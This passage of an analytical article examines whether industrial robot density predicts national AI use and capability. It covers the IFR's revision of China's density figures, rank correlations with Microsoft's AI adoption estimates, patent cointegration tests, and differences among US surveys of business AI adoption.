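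It is debatable whether the self-employed belong in the worker count. Someone who makes furniture alone in a workshop is unlikely to buy a robot arm, and the American figure matches a count of employees on company payrolls, which excludes the self-employed. Dividing China's 2024 robots by 105 million workers, to make the two countries more comparable, gives a density of about 193, which is higher than 166 but still far below the American 307.

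The revision also lowered the world average for 2024, from 177 in the 2025 yearbook to 132 in April. The IFR had put the 2023 average at 162, so an analyst who compared that figure with the revised one for 2024 would see density fall by almost a fifth in a year when the world's robot stock grew by 8.9%. With a world stock of 4.66 million robots, the change from 177 to 132 implies that about 90 million more workers were counted. China's revision accounts for about 86 million of them.

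The United States rose two places to eighth, according to The Robot Report, a trade site. At least one of those places came from China leaving the top ten, and American density rose only from 295 to 307.

Older analyses still contain the error. ITIF's *Chinese Manufacturers Use 12 Times More Robots Than U.S. Manufacturers* (2023) updated the wage-adjusted ranking with 2021 data and concluded that China had eight times as many robots as its wages predicted. South Korea had 4.8 times as many, Taiwan 3.2 and Singapore 2.8, while the United States had only 70% of its expected number. The calculation used a Chinese density of 322. If the workforce count was wrong by roughly a factor of three in 2021, as it was in 2023, the twelvefold lead over the United States in the title shrinks to about fourfold, and China would rank near Singapore and behind South Korea. ITIF's main point, that China uses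 more robots than its wages predict, would still hold.

Aaron Prather, who runs robotics programmes at the standards body ASTM International, welcomed the correction and said it would change how people talk about China as a robot power (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*). Not everyone will have noticed the change, so the figures of 470 and 567 will probably keep appearing in reports for years.

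### Weaknesses in the count of robots

The count of workers was the biggest problem, but the number of robots is also an estimate. The IFR assumes that robots stay in service for twelve years, and the effect of this assumption depends on how quickly a country has been buying them.

The IFR estimates a country's robot stock by assuming that robots last 12 years. If they really last 15, the true stock is 25% larger than the estimate in a country that installs the same number every year, but only about 5% larger in a country whose installations grow by 20% a year, because few of its robots are more than 12 years old. The 12-year assumption would then overstate China's stock relative to that of Germany, where installations have grown more slowly. Cheap robots that wear out in under five years would bias the comparison in the same direction if China has more of them.

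Economists often prefer to assume gradual wear, with a fixed share of the stock disappearing each year:

$S_t = (1-\delta)S_{t-1} + I_t$

In *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) calculated that the IFR's stock figures between 1993 and 2019 imply an average yearly loss rate, $\delta$, of only 4–7%. They recalculated the world's stock with rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and the higher rates gave a smaller stock from the same installations.

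According to their study of the database, robot makers and national associations give the IFR its data voluntarily, mainly so that the industry can follow its own market. The IFR so divides car and electronics makers into fine categories but leaves most other industries broad. Müller explains that, to protect its members' secrets, the IFR also moves robots to an "unspecified" category if fewer than four companies report sales in the original one. An increase in food-packaging robots in a small country may therefore not appear in the data as one. The share of unclassified robots has fallen sharply since 2005, so the problem is worse in long historical series.

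Long series have other breaks too. Japanese figures from before 2000 aren't comparable with later ones, and until 2010 the IFR published only a single total for North America.

Differences in robot quality are harder to adjust for, because the IFR counts units. Even robot prices wouldn't capture the whole investment, since the IFR estimates that the robot makes up only about a third of the cost of a working system. The rest goes on software, computers and other equipment, so two factories with identical robots may have spent very different sums on the parts that matter most for AI.

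The IFR sorts robots by type, industry and job, but not by whether they use learned AI. The world's five million robots could therefore gain AI controllers without any change in the IFR's count.

### Late figures and faster ones

Revised worker counts can change a density figure after publication. Figures published under the name *World Robotics 2025* put China's 2024 density at 567 in September 2025 and 166 the following April. The reliable figure came out more than 15 months after the end of the year it described. A forecast of AI adoption in 2026 based on the first figure would have used a number more than three times the reliable one.

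Robot orders are a faster signal because firms place them before installation and the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a North American industry group, reports them every quarter. Robert Little of the components maker Novanta told Demaitre that orders had recently surged, which he linked to more than $7 trillion in announced manufacturing investment and a shortage of skilled workers. But A3's figures cover only North America, and robots ordered for a new car plant may never be installed if the company cancels the plant.

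Acemoglu and Restrepo used customs records to measure robot imports in 129 countries, more than twice as many as in their IFR sample. They had to clean the data first, because Luxembourg looked like a huge buyer of robots when it was a port of entry for the rest of Europe, and Nigeria's recorded robot exports were so large that they were almost certainly a mistake. Trade figures also miss robots that a country makes for itself, which is why the two economists left out Japan. China would now pose the same problem, since domestic firms supply more than half of its new robots.

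Quarterly data on robot orders arrive sooner than annual data, but they don't explain why orders rose. A jump in either may reflect a new car model, a wage rise or a tax break.

### What installations and stock still show

People who use robot data can fairly reply that the revision changed the number of Chinese workers, not the number of Chinese robots. The IFR made this point when it published the new density, noting that China's robot stock is still by far the largest in the world. ameliakmichael agrees, and warns readers not to conclude that China lags in installing robots or that all the IFR's data are bad.

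Installation totals favour large countries, but we can adjust for this using the corrected worker counts. Dividing the robots each country installed in 2025 by the manufacturing workforce implied by its 2024 density gives the number of robots its factories are now buying per worker.

| Country | Manufacturing workers, 2024 | New robots, 2025 | New robots per 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 3.2 million | 30,000 | 93 |
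| Germany | 6.2 million | Under 25,000 | About 40 |
| Japan | 10.1 million | 36,219 | 36 |
| United States | 12.8 million | Almost 38,500 | 30 |
| China | 122 million | 354,000 | 29 |

China now buys robots at practically the same rate as the United States, although its robot density is only a little over half as high. Most Chinese purchases add to the stock of robots, while many American ones replace old robots. China's density rose by about 24 robots per 10,000 workers in 2024, compared with 12 in the United States. China would catch up in about 12 years if both densities kept rising by those amounts, or in about five if they kept their percentage growth rates. Jeff Burnstein, the president of A3, also expects China to advance quickly, according to Demaitre.

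Installations show where automation is growing, so the sceptics' arithmetic is no reason to avoid using them, but their argument about causes still applies. The IFR expects Korean demand to pick up in 2027 because car companies have already planned new investments, and it expects labour shortages to keep driving demand worldwide. Growth rates also depend on where a country starts. Samantha Mou, an analyst at the research firm Interact Analysis, told Demaitre that markets with few robots tend to grow faster than mature ones. India's installations grew by an average of 27% a year between 2020 and 2025, but the 2025 total was still below 10,500 robots, about 35% of South Korea's.

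## Do countries with more robots have stronger AI?

Robot density could still track national AI capability, even though the sceptics give good reasons to expect little from it. The quickest check is to rank countries on each measure and see how well the two rankings agree.

### Robot density and AI use in nine countries

Demaitre lists the IFR's ten most automated economies in 2024. The table compares robot density in nine of them with Microsoft's AI user shares for the first quarter of 2026. It leaves out Slovenia, seventh by density, because Microsoft's report gives exact shares only for the top 25 countries. Japan ranked 48th, but its share can be estimated from the 16.7% that Misra and colleagues report for the first half of 2025. It had since grown by 34.1%, to about 22.5%.

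| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | Rank by density | AI user share, early 2026 | Rank by use | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 1 | 37.1% | 3 | 4 |
| Singapore | 818 | 2 | 63.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Germany | 449 | 3 | 31.1% | 8 | 25 |
| Japan | 446 | 4 | About 22.5% | 9 | 25 |
| Sweden | 377 | 5 | 36.1% | 4 | 1 |
| Denmark | 329 | 6 | 31.2% | 7 | 1 |
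| United States | 307 | 7 | 31.3% | 6 | 1 |
| Taiwan | 302 | 8 | 31.8% | 5 | 9 |
| Switzerland | 294 | 9 | 37.8% | 2 | 49 |

Germany is third by density and eighth by use. The difference is five places, and its square is 25. Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling out. With $d$ for each country's difference in rank and $n$ for the number of countries, the rank correlation is

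$\rho = 1 - \dfrac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$

The squares add up to 116, and $n(n^2-1)$ is 9 × 80 = 720, so

$\rho = 1 - \dfrac{6 \times 116}{720} = 1 - \dfrac{696}{720} \approx 0.03$

A value of 1 would mean identical orders and −1 exactly opposite ones. A value of 0.03 means that knowing a country's place on the robot list is practically no help in predicting its place on the AI list. Slovenia almost certainly ranks between Germany and Japan, since its user share was 24.6% in the first half of 2025 and it has stayed outside the top 25. Adding it there changes the result only to 0.05.

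Nine countries are too few to rule out a real link, though. If robots and AI use were unrelated, chance alone would produce a correlation between about −0.35 and 0.35 roughly two thirds of the time. A correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The correlation also depends heavily on individual countries. It rises to 0.31 without Switzerland and falls to −0.33 without Singapore. Taiwan, the United States, Denmark and Germany are within 0.7 percentage points of one another on AI use, so their order is close to arbitrary. Reversing the order of those four would change the correlation to 0.30.

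South Korea's AI adoption rate among working-age people rose to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports that this moved Korea up to 12th in the world. Switzerland was 14th a quarter earlier, so Korea has probably overtaken it. If the other countries kept their order, the correlation changes again, to 0.17.

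### Where China goes

China's user share was 15.4% in the first half of 2025. Microsoft lists the 15 economies where the share has grown fastest since then, all by at least 24.6%. China isn't on the list, so its share in early 2026 was at most about 19.2% (15.4 × 1.246). That is below Japan's share, and China ranks last of the ten.

On the IFR's revised figures, China also ranks last of the ten by robot density, so its difference in rank is zero. The squared differences still add up to 116, but with ten countries $n(n^2-1)$ is now 990, so the correlation rises from 0.03 to 0.30 even though nothing has changed among the other nine.

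Before the IFR corrected its count of Chinese workers in April 2026, China ranked third. The old figure would have given a slightly negative correlation. The last two rows of the next table show what would happen if Microsoft's estimate of Chinese AI use were too low.

| Treatment of China | China's rank by density | China's rank by use | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
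| Left out | None | None | 116 | 0.03 |
| Revised density | 10 | 10 | 116 | 0.30 |
| Old density | 3 | 10 | 174 | −0.05 |
| Revised density, AI use just above Japan's | 10 | 9 | 128 | 0.22 |
| Revised density, AI use second to Singapore's | 10 | 2 | 190 | −0.15 |

None of these values is far enough from zero to mean much. But a writer could cite 0.30 to argue that robots and AI are linked, or −0.05 to deny it, and both values would be based on figures the IFR published for the same year.

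### How Microsoft estimates AI use

The last two rows are worth taking seriously because of how Misra and colleagues build the user share. They multiply three quantities:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of people with a desktop device) × (a factor for mobile use)

The first comes from anonymised records of Windows computers, which show visits to a list of AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. The team excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because people who barely use their computers would lower the estimate.

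Many people refuse to send Microsoft these records. Where the share who agree, $\alpha$, is below the world average, $\bar\alpha$, the team mixes the country's own figure, $\gamma$, with the global one, $\bar\gamma$:

$\gamma_{\text{adjusted}} = \dfrac{\alpha}{\bar\alpha}\,\gamma + \left(1 - \dfrac{\alpha}{\bar\alpha}\right)\bar\gamma$

Suppose people in a country agree half as often as the world average, and 40% of those who agree use AI, against 16% worldwide. The adjusted figure is then 28%. Misra and colleagues say the problem is worst in parts of Europe but don't name the countries. Four of the nine countries in the comparison are European. If Germany is affected, its true rank may be higher than eighth.

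Windows records miss phones, so the team scales up the desktop figure by each country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, then subtracts the people it would otherwise count twice. If 20% of people use AI on a computer and 25% on a phone, the combined share is 20 + 25 − 5 = 40%. Subtracting 5 assumes that the two habits are unrelated. People who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, so the method may slightly overstate the total.

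China is a difficult case for this method because Microsoft has little data there. The services on the 2025 list include DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. The paper's table gives China 15.4%, but that figure averages data going back to late 2024, and a chart of three-month averages shows Chinese use climbing from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released a new model in January 2025. China's ranking is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, which would weaken the 0.30.

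### Income, and the countries outside the top ten

Income could distort the comparison in either direction. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI user share and GDP per person across all the economies they could compare, far higher than any correlation with robot density. Among the nine highly automated countries, the correlation is only 0.42, because South Korea and Taiwan use much more AI than expected for their incomes, while the United States and Denmark use less.

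Within this group, density tends to be lower where income is higher. Switzerland has the highest income of the nine and the lowest density, and South Korea has the second-lowest income and the highest density. The rank correlation between income and density is −0.27. A partial correlation estimates how density and use would be related if income were equal everywhere:

$\rho_{DU \cdot Y} = \dfrac{\rho_{DU} - \rho_{DY}\,\rho_{UY}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{DY}^2)(1-\rho_{UY}^2)}}$

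Here $D$ is density, $U$ is AI use and $Y$ is income. Substituting 0.03, −0.27 and 0.42 gives about 0.16. Controlling for income therefore slightly strengthens the association between robot density and AI use, but not enough to distinguish it from chance.

All nine countries have more than twice the world's average robot density, so a link between robots and AI that holds across heavily and lightly automated countries might not show up among them. Demaitre has densities for a few less automated countries: Canada (241), Mexico (62) and, from an older count by the manufacturers' association Make UK, the United Kingdom (112). With these three, China and Slovenia added, the rank correlation across all 14 countries is again 0.16.

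Britain accounts for much of the mismatch between robot density and AI use. It has about a quarter of Germany's robot density, but 42.2% of its working-age population uses generative AI, against Germany's 31.1%. Only Singapore is in both the top ten for robot density and Microsoft's top ten for AI use. Norway, Ireland, New Zealand and Qatar are among the heaviest users of AI but not among the most automated economies. France and Spain, also heavy users, rank between 11th and 20th by robot density, according to the IFR.

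### Robot density and leading models

Frontier capability is harder to compare because so few countries have any. Of the nine, only the United States (50) and South Korea (5) had more than one notable AI model in 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. The other seven had one or none. With so many ties, the squared-differences formula doesn't work, so the correlation is calculated from averaged ranks and is about 0.1.

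Including China, which has 30 notable models, raises the correlation to about 0.2 with its old robot density, because China then ranks third by robots and second by models. With the revised density, the correlation falls to about −0.2. The correction to China's workforce figure therefore made robots look like a better sign of AI use but a worse sign of frontier capability, since China is low on AI use and high on frontier capability.

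Total robot numbers seem to track AI strength much better. Among the five countries that installed the most robots in 2025, the rank correlation between installations and notable AI models is 0.72. But that may only reflect the size of the Chinese and American economies, and electricity consumption or the number of engineering graduates would probably track AI strength about as well.

### Whether robots come first

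A fairer test of a leading indicator compares robot density at the end of 2024 with the growth in AI use afterwards.

| Country | Rank by density, 2024 | AI user share, first half of 2025 | Gain by early 2026, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1 | 25.9% | 11.2 |
| Japan | 4 | 16.7% | 5.7 |
| Switzerland | 9 | 32.4% | 5.4 |
| Taiwan | 8 | 26.4% | 5.4 |
| United States | 7 | 26.3% | 5.0 |
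| Sweden | 5 | 31.2% | 4.9 |
| Singapore | 2 | 58.6% | 4.8 |
| Germany | 3 | 26.5% | 4.6 |
| Denmark | 6 | 26.6% | 4.6 |

The rank correlation between robot density and the gain is close to zero. Measuring growth in percent, which favours countries that started low, raises the correlation to 0.13.

South Korea is the most automated country in the world and had by far the largest gain, but GPT-5's better Korean explains that gain more directly than robot density does. Microsoft gives a similar explanation for Japan, where the accuracy of leading models on one standard test in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o. Factory robots played no part in that improvement. Without South Korea, the correlation between robot density and the gain is about −0.4.

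In 2025, a forecaster could have made better predictions from countries' existing AI use than from robot density. Ranking the nine countries by their AI use in the first half of that year predicts their order in early 2026 with a rank correlation of 0.62. Adding robot density would be justified only if it improved on this, and South Korea is the only one of the nine that density places correctly and the AI-use ranking does not.

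Factory know-how may take more than a year to show up in AI use, so older robot data is worth testing too. On the figures ITIF used, South Korea, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the United States ranked in the same order by robot density in 2017 as in 2024. The older ranking therefore predicts AI use among these five in 2026 no better than the newer one. The correlation is 0.2, which is not meaningful with only five countries. Robot density changes so slowly that the ranking is close to a fixed trait of each country, and a fixed trait can't signal when a country's AI is about to take off.

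ITIF's wage-adjusted ranking seems closer to the capacity that Ding's theory describes, but it tracks AI use no better. Seven countries in the 2017 ranking, ordered from best to worst after the adjustment, were South Korea, Thailand, China, Japan, Germany, Sweden and the United States. The rank correlation between this order and AI use in early 2026 is −0.21. Thailand, third of 27 in the adjusted ranking, had an AI user share of only 12.4%, according to InfoQuest. The seven are not a fair sample of the 27 because they include the countries that the adjustment moved the most, but those are the cases where the adjustment should have helped.

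The Automation Readiness Index of 2018 scored 25 countries on how well their policies for innovation, education and the labour market would prepare them for automation and AI. The Economist Intelligence Unit produced it with ABB, a robot maker. South Korea came first, followed by Germany, Singapore and Japan. Eight years later, Singapore is second in the world by AI use and South Korea has climbed to 12th, but Germany was 23rd in early 2026 and Japan 48th. The index was a worse forecast of frontier AI capability, since neither the United States nor China made its top five. Its scores rated policy, so even its successes are little evidence that robot adoption predicts AI strength.

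### The Global Automation Atlas

Studies of many more countries could settle more than these small samples can. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) estimates how much work each of 124 countries could automate. The estimates are based on about 2.3 million judgements by a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one for each pairing of a country with one of 18,797 standard work tasks from O\*NET, an American database of occupations.

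For each pair, the model rated from 0 to 3 how much of the task current technology could take over at a reasonable cost in that country. A task rated 2 or more counts as "exposed". The model also picked the main kind of technology for the job from five options. One is physical execution, which covers robots and other machines that act on the world, and the other four cover software that follows rules, plans, classifies or transforms information. A separate label records whether the technology would need AI. A welding robot on a fixed program would count as physical execution without AI.

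The team then checked the ratings against data on real robots. They calculated the share of each country's manufacturing tasks exposed through physical execution and compared it with two sets of figures.

| Robot measure | Countries | Correlation with exposure to physical automation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of manufacturing firms using industrial robots, 2022 (Eurostat) | 23 | 0.690 |
| Logarithm of robot density, 2024 (IFR) | 19 | 0.476 |

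These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points lie along a straight line. Taking the logarithm of density keeps South Korea's extreme value from dominating. The squared correlation is the share of variation that the line accounts for, about 48% for the share of firms with robots and 23% for density. With only 19 countries, the density correlation is very uncertain, and a standard approximation puts its plausible range at about 0.03 to 0.77.

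The share of firms fits better, which agrees with the argument that counting adopters is more informative than counting machines. The difference could also arise because the two samples don't cover the same set of countries.

Neither correlation is evidence that countries with more robots have stronger AI. Both compare robots with a language model's estimates of where machines could do physical work, and Garg and colleagues use them to check those estimates. The model's training data may also have included information about South Korean and German robots, in which case part of the agreement is recall. Garg and colleagues acknowledge the general risk and note that agreement between different models can reflect shared errors. When they had a second model rate the tasks without naming a country, its ratings matched the first model's 75.1% of the time on whether a task was exposed.

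Neither robot correlation controls for income, and the same study shows how much that can matter. Across 109 countries, the share of exposed tasks correlates at 0.885 with how heavily people use ChatGPT, but at only 0.162 after controlling for income, internet access and region. For use of Anthropic's Claude per person, across 95 countries, the correlation fell from 0.633 to −0.156. The correlations with the share of use that is for work rose instead, from 0.201 to 0.403 for ChatGPT and from 0.342 to 0.469 for Claude. It is therefore unclear whether the same controls would strengthen or weaken the robot correlations.

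### Predicting countries left out of the fitting

The Atlas includes the kind of test that robot density needs to pass. Garg and colleagues used Eurostat data on the share of firms with at least ten employees that use any AI, broken down into nine sectors in 23 countries. Their baseline combined fixed scores for each industry with a measure of how prepared each country is for AI. They then added the Atlas's country-specific rating of how much work AI could automate. They fitted both versions on 22 countries at a time and predicted the remaining one.

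The typical error fell from 11.7 to 10.8 percentage points, a real but small gain of about 8%, and the predictions improved in 19 of the 23 countries. The gain came from broad differences between countries and between sectors. Once the team removed those averages, the Atlas's remaining country-by-sector detail was, if anything, slightly wrong (a correlation of −0.299).

A second test used a World Bank survey of the methods and equipment firms use for everyday business functions, from handwritten records to specialised digital systems. Replacing fixed industry scores with country-specific ones reduced the error by 12.6% overall, and the error fell in 11 of 12 countries or country groups. Most of those countries, such as Bangladesh, Kenya and Viet Nam, are much poorer than the ones that dominate robot statistics.

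Someone could rerun the Eurostat test with robot density in place of the Atlas rating and see whether the predictions still improve. The test would cover 23 countries, with a sensible baseline and a measure of AI use by firms, which is much closer to factory automation than chatbot use is. Garg and colleagues did not run this version, but they show that country-specific information can improve on a decent baseline, so robot density might too.

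China's potential and actual use differ. It has the largest share of exposed tasks of any country in the Atlas, at 61.6%, but Microsoft's estimates place it behind all nine of the highly automated countries in actual use.

### Do robot patents and AI patents move together?

Patents offer a much longer record than usage data. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026) counts patent families, which group the filings for one invention in different countries, from 1980 to 2018. It finds 257,680 for core AI, such as machine learning methods; 50,733 for traditional robots, which follow programmed rules; and 7,626 for AI-enhanced robots.

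Simple correlation would be useless here because all three series grew over the period, and any two series that grow will correlate, even unrelated ones such as AI patents and cinema ticket prices. Guidetti and colleagues therefore tested for cointegration, in which two series wander without a fixed average but never drift far apart. Petrol and crude oil prices are a familiar example. Either can change greatly over 20 years, but a wide gap between them tends to close.

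The test has two steps. The first fits a line between the two series,

$Y_t = a + bX_t + e_t$

where $Y_t$ and $X_t$ might be core AI patents and AI-enhanced robot patents in year $t$, and $e_t$ is the gap between the actual value and the line. The second step checks whether the gap itself wanders. If it keeps returning to zero, the two series share a long-run trend. The result is a single number, and the more negative it is, the stronger the evidence. With about 40 yearly observations, a value below roughly −3.5 counts as significant at the usual 5% level.

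| Home of the patent applicants | Core AI and AI-enhanced robots | Core AI and traditional robots | AI-enhanced and traditional robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | −4.71 | −0.81 | −8.20 |
| United States | −0.79 | −1.51 | −0.04 |
| European Union | −1.97 | −2.79 | −2.48 |
| Japan | −1.92 | −1.26 | −2.53 |
| South Korea | −1.58 | −3.57 | −2.78 |

Among Chinese applicants, core AI shares a trend with AI-enhanced robots, and AI-enhanced robots share one with traditional robots. Among American applicants, no pair shares a trend. Among South Korean applicants, the only sign of a shared trend is a borderline result for core AI and traditional robots.

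The Chinese pattern holds when patents are sorted by the office that received them, which includes foreign companies' filings, but some other results change. Patents filed in Europe show a shared trend between core AI and traditional robots (−4.54) that is absent among European applicants. Those filed at the American office show a borderline link between the two kinds of robot (−3.37) and none between robots and core AI. Outside China, the findings depend a good deal on how one assigns a patent to a country.

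Guidetti and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each country organises innovation. In their account, the Chinese state steers firms, universities and technology companies into joint work, whereas American companies compete and buy each other with little coordination. Universities filed 22.7% of Chinese AI patent families and only 2.1% of American ones. Their explanation is plausible, but they say their tests don't identify causes. The Chinese link could also partly reflect wording, because the team classed a robot patent as AI-enhanced if its title or abstract contained an AI-related keyword. If applicants began adding fashionable terms such as "intelligent" to ordinary robot patents during the AI boom, the two series would rise together without any closer technical connection.

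Cointegration also can't show which series leads. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ in the first step asks essentially the same question, and a shared trend fits equally well with AI research feeding into robots, robot makers creating demand for AI, or a government programme that pays for both. In theory, when two series are cointegrated, at least one of them must help to predict the other, but the test doesn't reveal which. For that, one estimates how each series responds when a gap opens between them:

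$\Delta Y_t = -\lambda\,(Y_{t-1} - a - bX_{t-1}) + \text{short-run terms} + \text{noise}$

Here $\Delta Y_t$ is the change in $Y$ this year, and $\lambda$ is the share of last year's gap that $Y$ closes. If only robot patents adjust to close the gap, AI leads and robots follow. If only AI patents do, robot patents could be a leading indicator. Guidetti and colleagues mention that such a model is possible but don't report one.

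The column for core AI and traditional robots is the most relevant to the IFR's figures, since most factory robots are traditional. In that column, China, which has the most robots, shows no sign of a shared trend. The link in China is with robots that already contain AI, which the IFR doesn't count separately.

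## Do firms that automate early also adopt AI early?

Nine or ten countries are too few to test whether robots make AI easier to adopt, but researchers can check thousands of firms. If a plant's robots make the next technology easier to install, firms that automated early should also adopt AI early. To test this, researchers first need to know which firms use AI, and estimates of AI use among US firms in late 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, depending on who ran the survey and how they counted.

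### Why surveys disagree about how many firms use AI

The most frequently updated American source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample every two weeks, so each business answers about every 12 weeks.

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, describes how the Bureau changed its question about AI use. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then widened this to "any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounting and other office work. According to the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, 10% of firms used AI by the old wording in September 2025, and 17.3% did by the new wording in November. Hardly any of that jump can be real growth, since the old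 series had taken more than a year and a half to rise from 4.6% to 10%.

The wording changed again in October 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" and explain that this used to be called AI. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's table of the results, lists national use at 24.6% in the last survey before the change, 24.2% in the first after it and 25.0% in the two weeks to November 1. The new name seems to have had little effect on the national rate.

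Large American firms use AI much more than small ones, but size makes little difference among small firms. Averaged over the six surveys to early October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four employees and 22.1% of those with 10 to 19. The Eurostat data that Garg and colleagues used to test their predictions cover only firms with at least ten employees, but leaving out the smallest American firms would barely change the American figure. Differences in survey wording are probably a bigger obstacle to comparing the American and European figures.

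*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census Bureau's figure for AI adoption with two other surveys. The Census Bureau estimated that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. In a survey of individuals, about 41% of the workforce used generative AI for work. In a survey of executives, firms that used AI employed about 78% of the labour force.

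The 18% and the 78% are different kinds of average. Let $x_i$ be 1 if firm $i$ uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, $n_i$ its number of employees and $N$ the number of firms. Then

$\text{share of firms} = \dfrac{\sum_i x_i}{N} \qquad \text{employment-weighted share} = \dfrac{\sum_i n_i x_i}{\sum_i n_i}$

Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but have 56.2% of the employees, so the second average mostly describes large companies.

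Allen thinks differences in samples and units of analysis are the biggest reason for the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports both averages for the same survey. They are 18% and 32% for November 2025 to January 2026, so weighting closes only 14 of the 60 points between the Census Bureau and the executives. Allen's other explanations must therefore account for much of the gap. Firms answering the Census Bureau may still be thinking of substantial uses, since the survey was originally meant to capture those, and about a tenth say they don't know. Senior executives may feel pressure to report that their company uses AI.

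Other surveys of executives also give high figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. The best-known figure, which Stanford HAI takes from the consultancy McKinsey, is that 88% of respondents said in 2025 that their organisation used AI in at least one business function. Stanford HAI advises treating this figure as a sign of the direction of change.

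Payment records don't depend on what people remember or want to admit. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* put adoption at 46.6%, far above the Census Bureau's figure at the time. Ramp sells corporate cards and can see what its customers buy, but those customers may not be typical, and a single cheap subscription counts the same as a company-wide contract. By September 2026, more than half of businesses had paid for an AI product, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

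| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Innovation Group, from the Census Bureau | American firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | 10% |
| Kent Applied, from the Census Bureau | American firms using AI in any business function | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
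| Allen, from the Real-Time Population Survey | American workers using generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| FRED Blog | Businesses paying for an AI product | September 2026 | Over 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries, according to executives | Published in early 2026 | 69% |
| Allen, from the Survey of Business Uncertainty | American workforce employed by firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |
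| Stanford HAI, from McKinsey | Respondents worldwide whose organisation uses AI | 2025 | 88% |

Comparisons between countries or over time need figures from the same survey. Taking one country's figure from the top of this table and another's from the bottom can produce almost any ranking.

### AI in factories and AI in offices

For a manufacturer, the old Census question's "producing goods" means the factory, while the newer "any business function" also includes the office. The difference between the two answers gives a rough idea of where manufacturers use AI.

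| Sector | Firms using AI to produce goods or services, September 2025 | Firms using AI in any function, end of 2025 | Workers using generative AI for work, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | About 23% | About 33% | 62% |
| Finance | About 17% | About 30% | 63% |
| Manufacturing | About 5% | About 12% | About 40% |

The figures come from Allen, but the first column and all three manufacturing figures are calculated from the increases given in the note. The new wording raised the manufacturing figure by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%, which implies a rise from about 4.7% to about 12.2%. In professional services it raised the figure by only 47%. A law firm that uses AI to draft a contract is using it to produce what it sells, while a pump maker that does the same is not.

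Of the manufacturers that use AI, perhaps two in five use it in production, and the rest seem to use it for the same office work as other firms. Manufacturing employees are also about as likely to use generative AI for work as the average American worker, and their use grew faster over the year than that of workers in any other sector Allen compares.

Robot adoption might plausibly predict adoption of industrial AI, which is used for jobs such as inspection, maintenance and production planning and depends on equipment and records from the production line. There is much less reason to expect it to predict chatbot use, because a sales department can start using a chatbot without any production equipment.

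Factories seem to have adopted AI very suddenly if the change in the question's wording is ignored. Digit, which sells software to manufacturers, reports in *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* that use rose from 1.8% in September 2023 to 13.9% in February 2026. The new question accounts for about 7.5 of those 12.1 points. If the ratio between results from the two wordings had stayed the same, the old question would have given about 5.4% in February, still three times the starting level.

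A change to the examples of AI in the Census question may cause another break in the data. The old examples were machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition. The October 2026 version includes computer vision for quality control, the first example a plant manager would recognise from the factory floor. Manufacturers' reported AI use could rise for that reason alone, even though the national total hardly moved.

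Services remain well ahead of manufacturing in AI use. In the survey period ending May 3, 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, against 19.8% of all firms and about 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the rate is 50% to 60%. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, are even rarer in factories than AI in general. In the McKinsey survey, 91% of respondents reported no use of agents in manufacturing, the highest share for any function.

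### What firms adopt before industrial AI

Researchers who study the order of adoption usually find that firms adopt simpler technologies before more advanced ones. In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, an OECD working paper, Calvino, Costa and Haerle used firm-level data from 15 countries to track AI, big data analysis, robotics, 3D printing and the internet of things (machines and sensors that send data over a network). They found that advanced technologies tend to build on simpler ones that make them possible. Robotics and AI are both among the advanced technologies, so a firm that has one may well have the other because it already had the simpler technologies both build on. Robots needn't be a step towards AI.

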